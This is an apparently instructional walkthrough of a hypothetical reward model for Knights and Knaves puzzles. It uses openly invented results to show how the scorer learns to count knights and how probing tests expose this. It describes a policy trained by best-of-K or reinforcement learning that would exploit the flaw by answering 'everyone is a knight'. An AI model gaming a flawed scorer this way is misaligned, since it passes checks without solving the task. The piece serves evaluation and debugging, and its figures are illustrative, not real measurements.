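In this hypothetical example, a developer trains a reward model on 1,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to five inhabitants. Each puzzle provides one pair of answers, one correct and one wrong. A program makes the wrong answer by changing one knight in the correct answer to a knave. The results below are invented, and each test that uses pairs has 1,000 of them.

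| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Random split, duplicates removed | 97% (96% to 98% over five training runs) |
| Same pairs, untrained model | 55% |
| Same pairs, rule that picks the answer with more knights | 100% |
| Seven inhabitants | 96% |
| Second puzzle generator | 95% |
| New names | 96% |
| Same two answers, with the puzzle changed to reverse the right choice | 54% of single choices right, both right in 12% of cases |
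| Unsolvable puzzles, with "no solution" as a candidate | "No solution" scores highest for 5% |
| Valid and invalid everyday arguments | 56%, compared with 55% for the untrained model |

The first result has a margin of error of 1.1 points and varies little between runs, so it is a reliable measure of in-distribution accuracy. But the one-feature rule shows that the scorer could be counting knights, because every wrong answer has one knight fewer than the right one. Testing with larger puzzles, a second generator or new names doesn't reveal this, because the same program still makes the wrong answers. When the right choice is reversed, the scorer usually picks the same answer as before, which suggests that its choice depends little on the puzzle. The one-point difference on everyday arguments is well within the margin of error, so there is no sign of transfer.

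The developer can search for failures without training a policy, because a five-person puzzle has only 32 possible answers and the scorer can rate them all. Suppose "everyone is a knight" gets the highest score on 180 of 200 puzzles but is correct on only six. On those 180 puzzles, best-of-K would choose that answer whenever it appeared in the sample, and reinforcement learning would train a policy to give it almost every time.

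The developer could now make the wrong answers by changing knaves into knights as often as knights into knaves, then retrain the scorer and repeat every test. Accuracy on a new random split might fall to 90%, because counting knights would no longer help. If the scorer also got both choices right in 70% of the reversed cases instead of 12%, it would be a better judge of the puzzles despite its lower accuracy on the random split.
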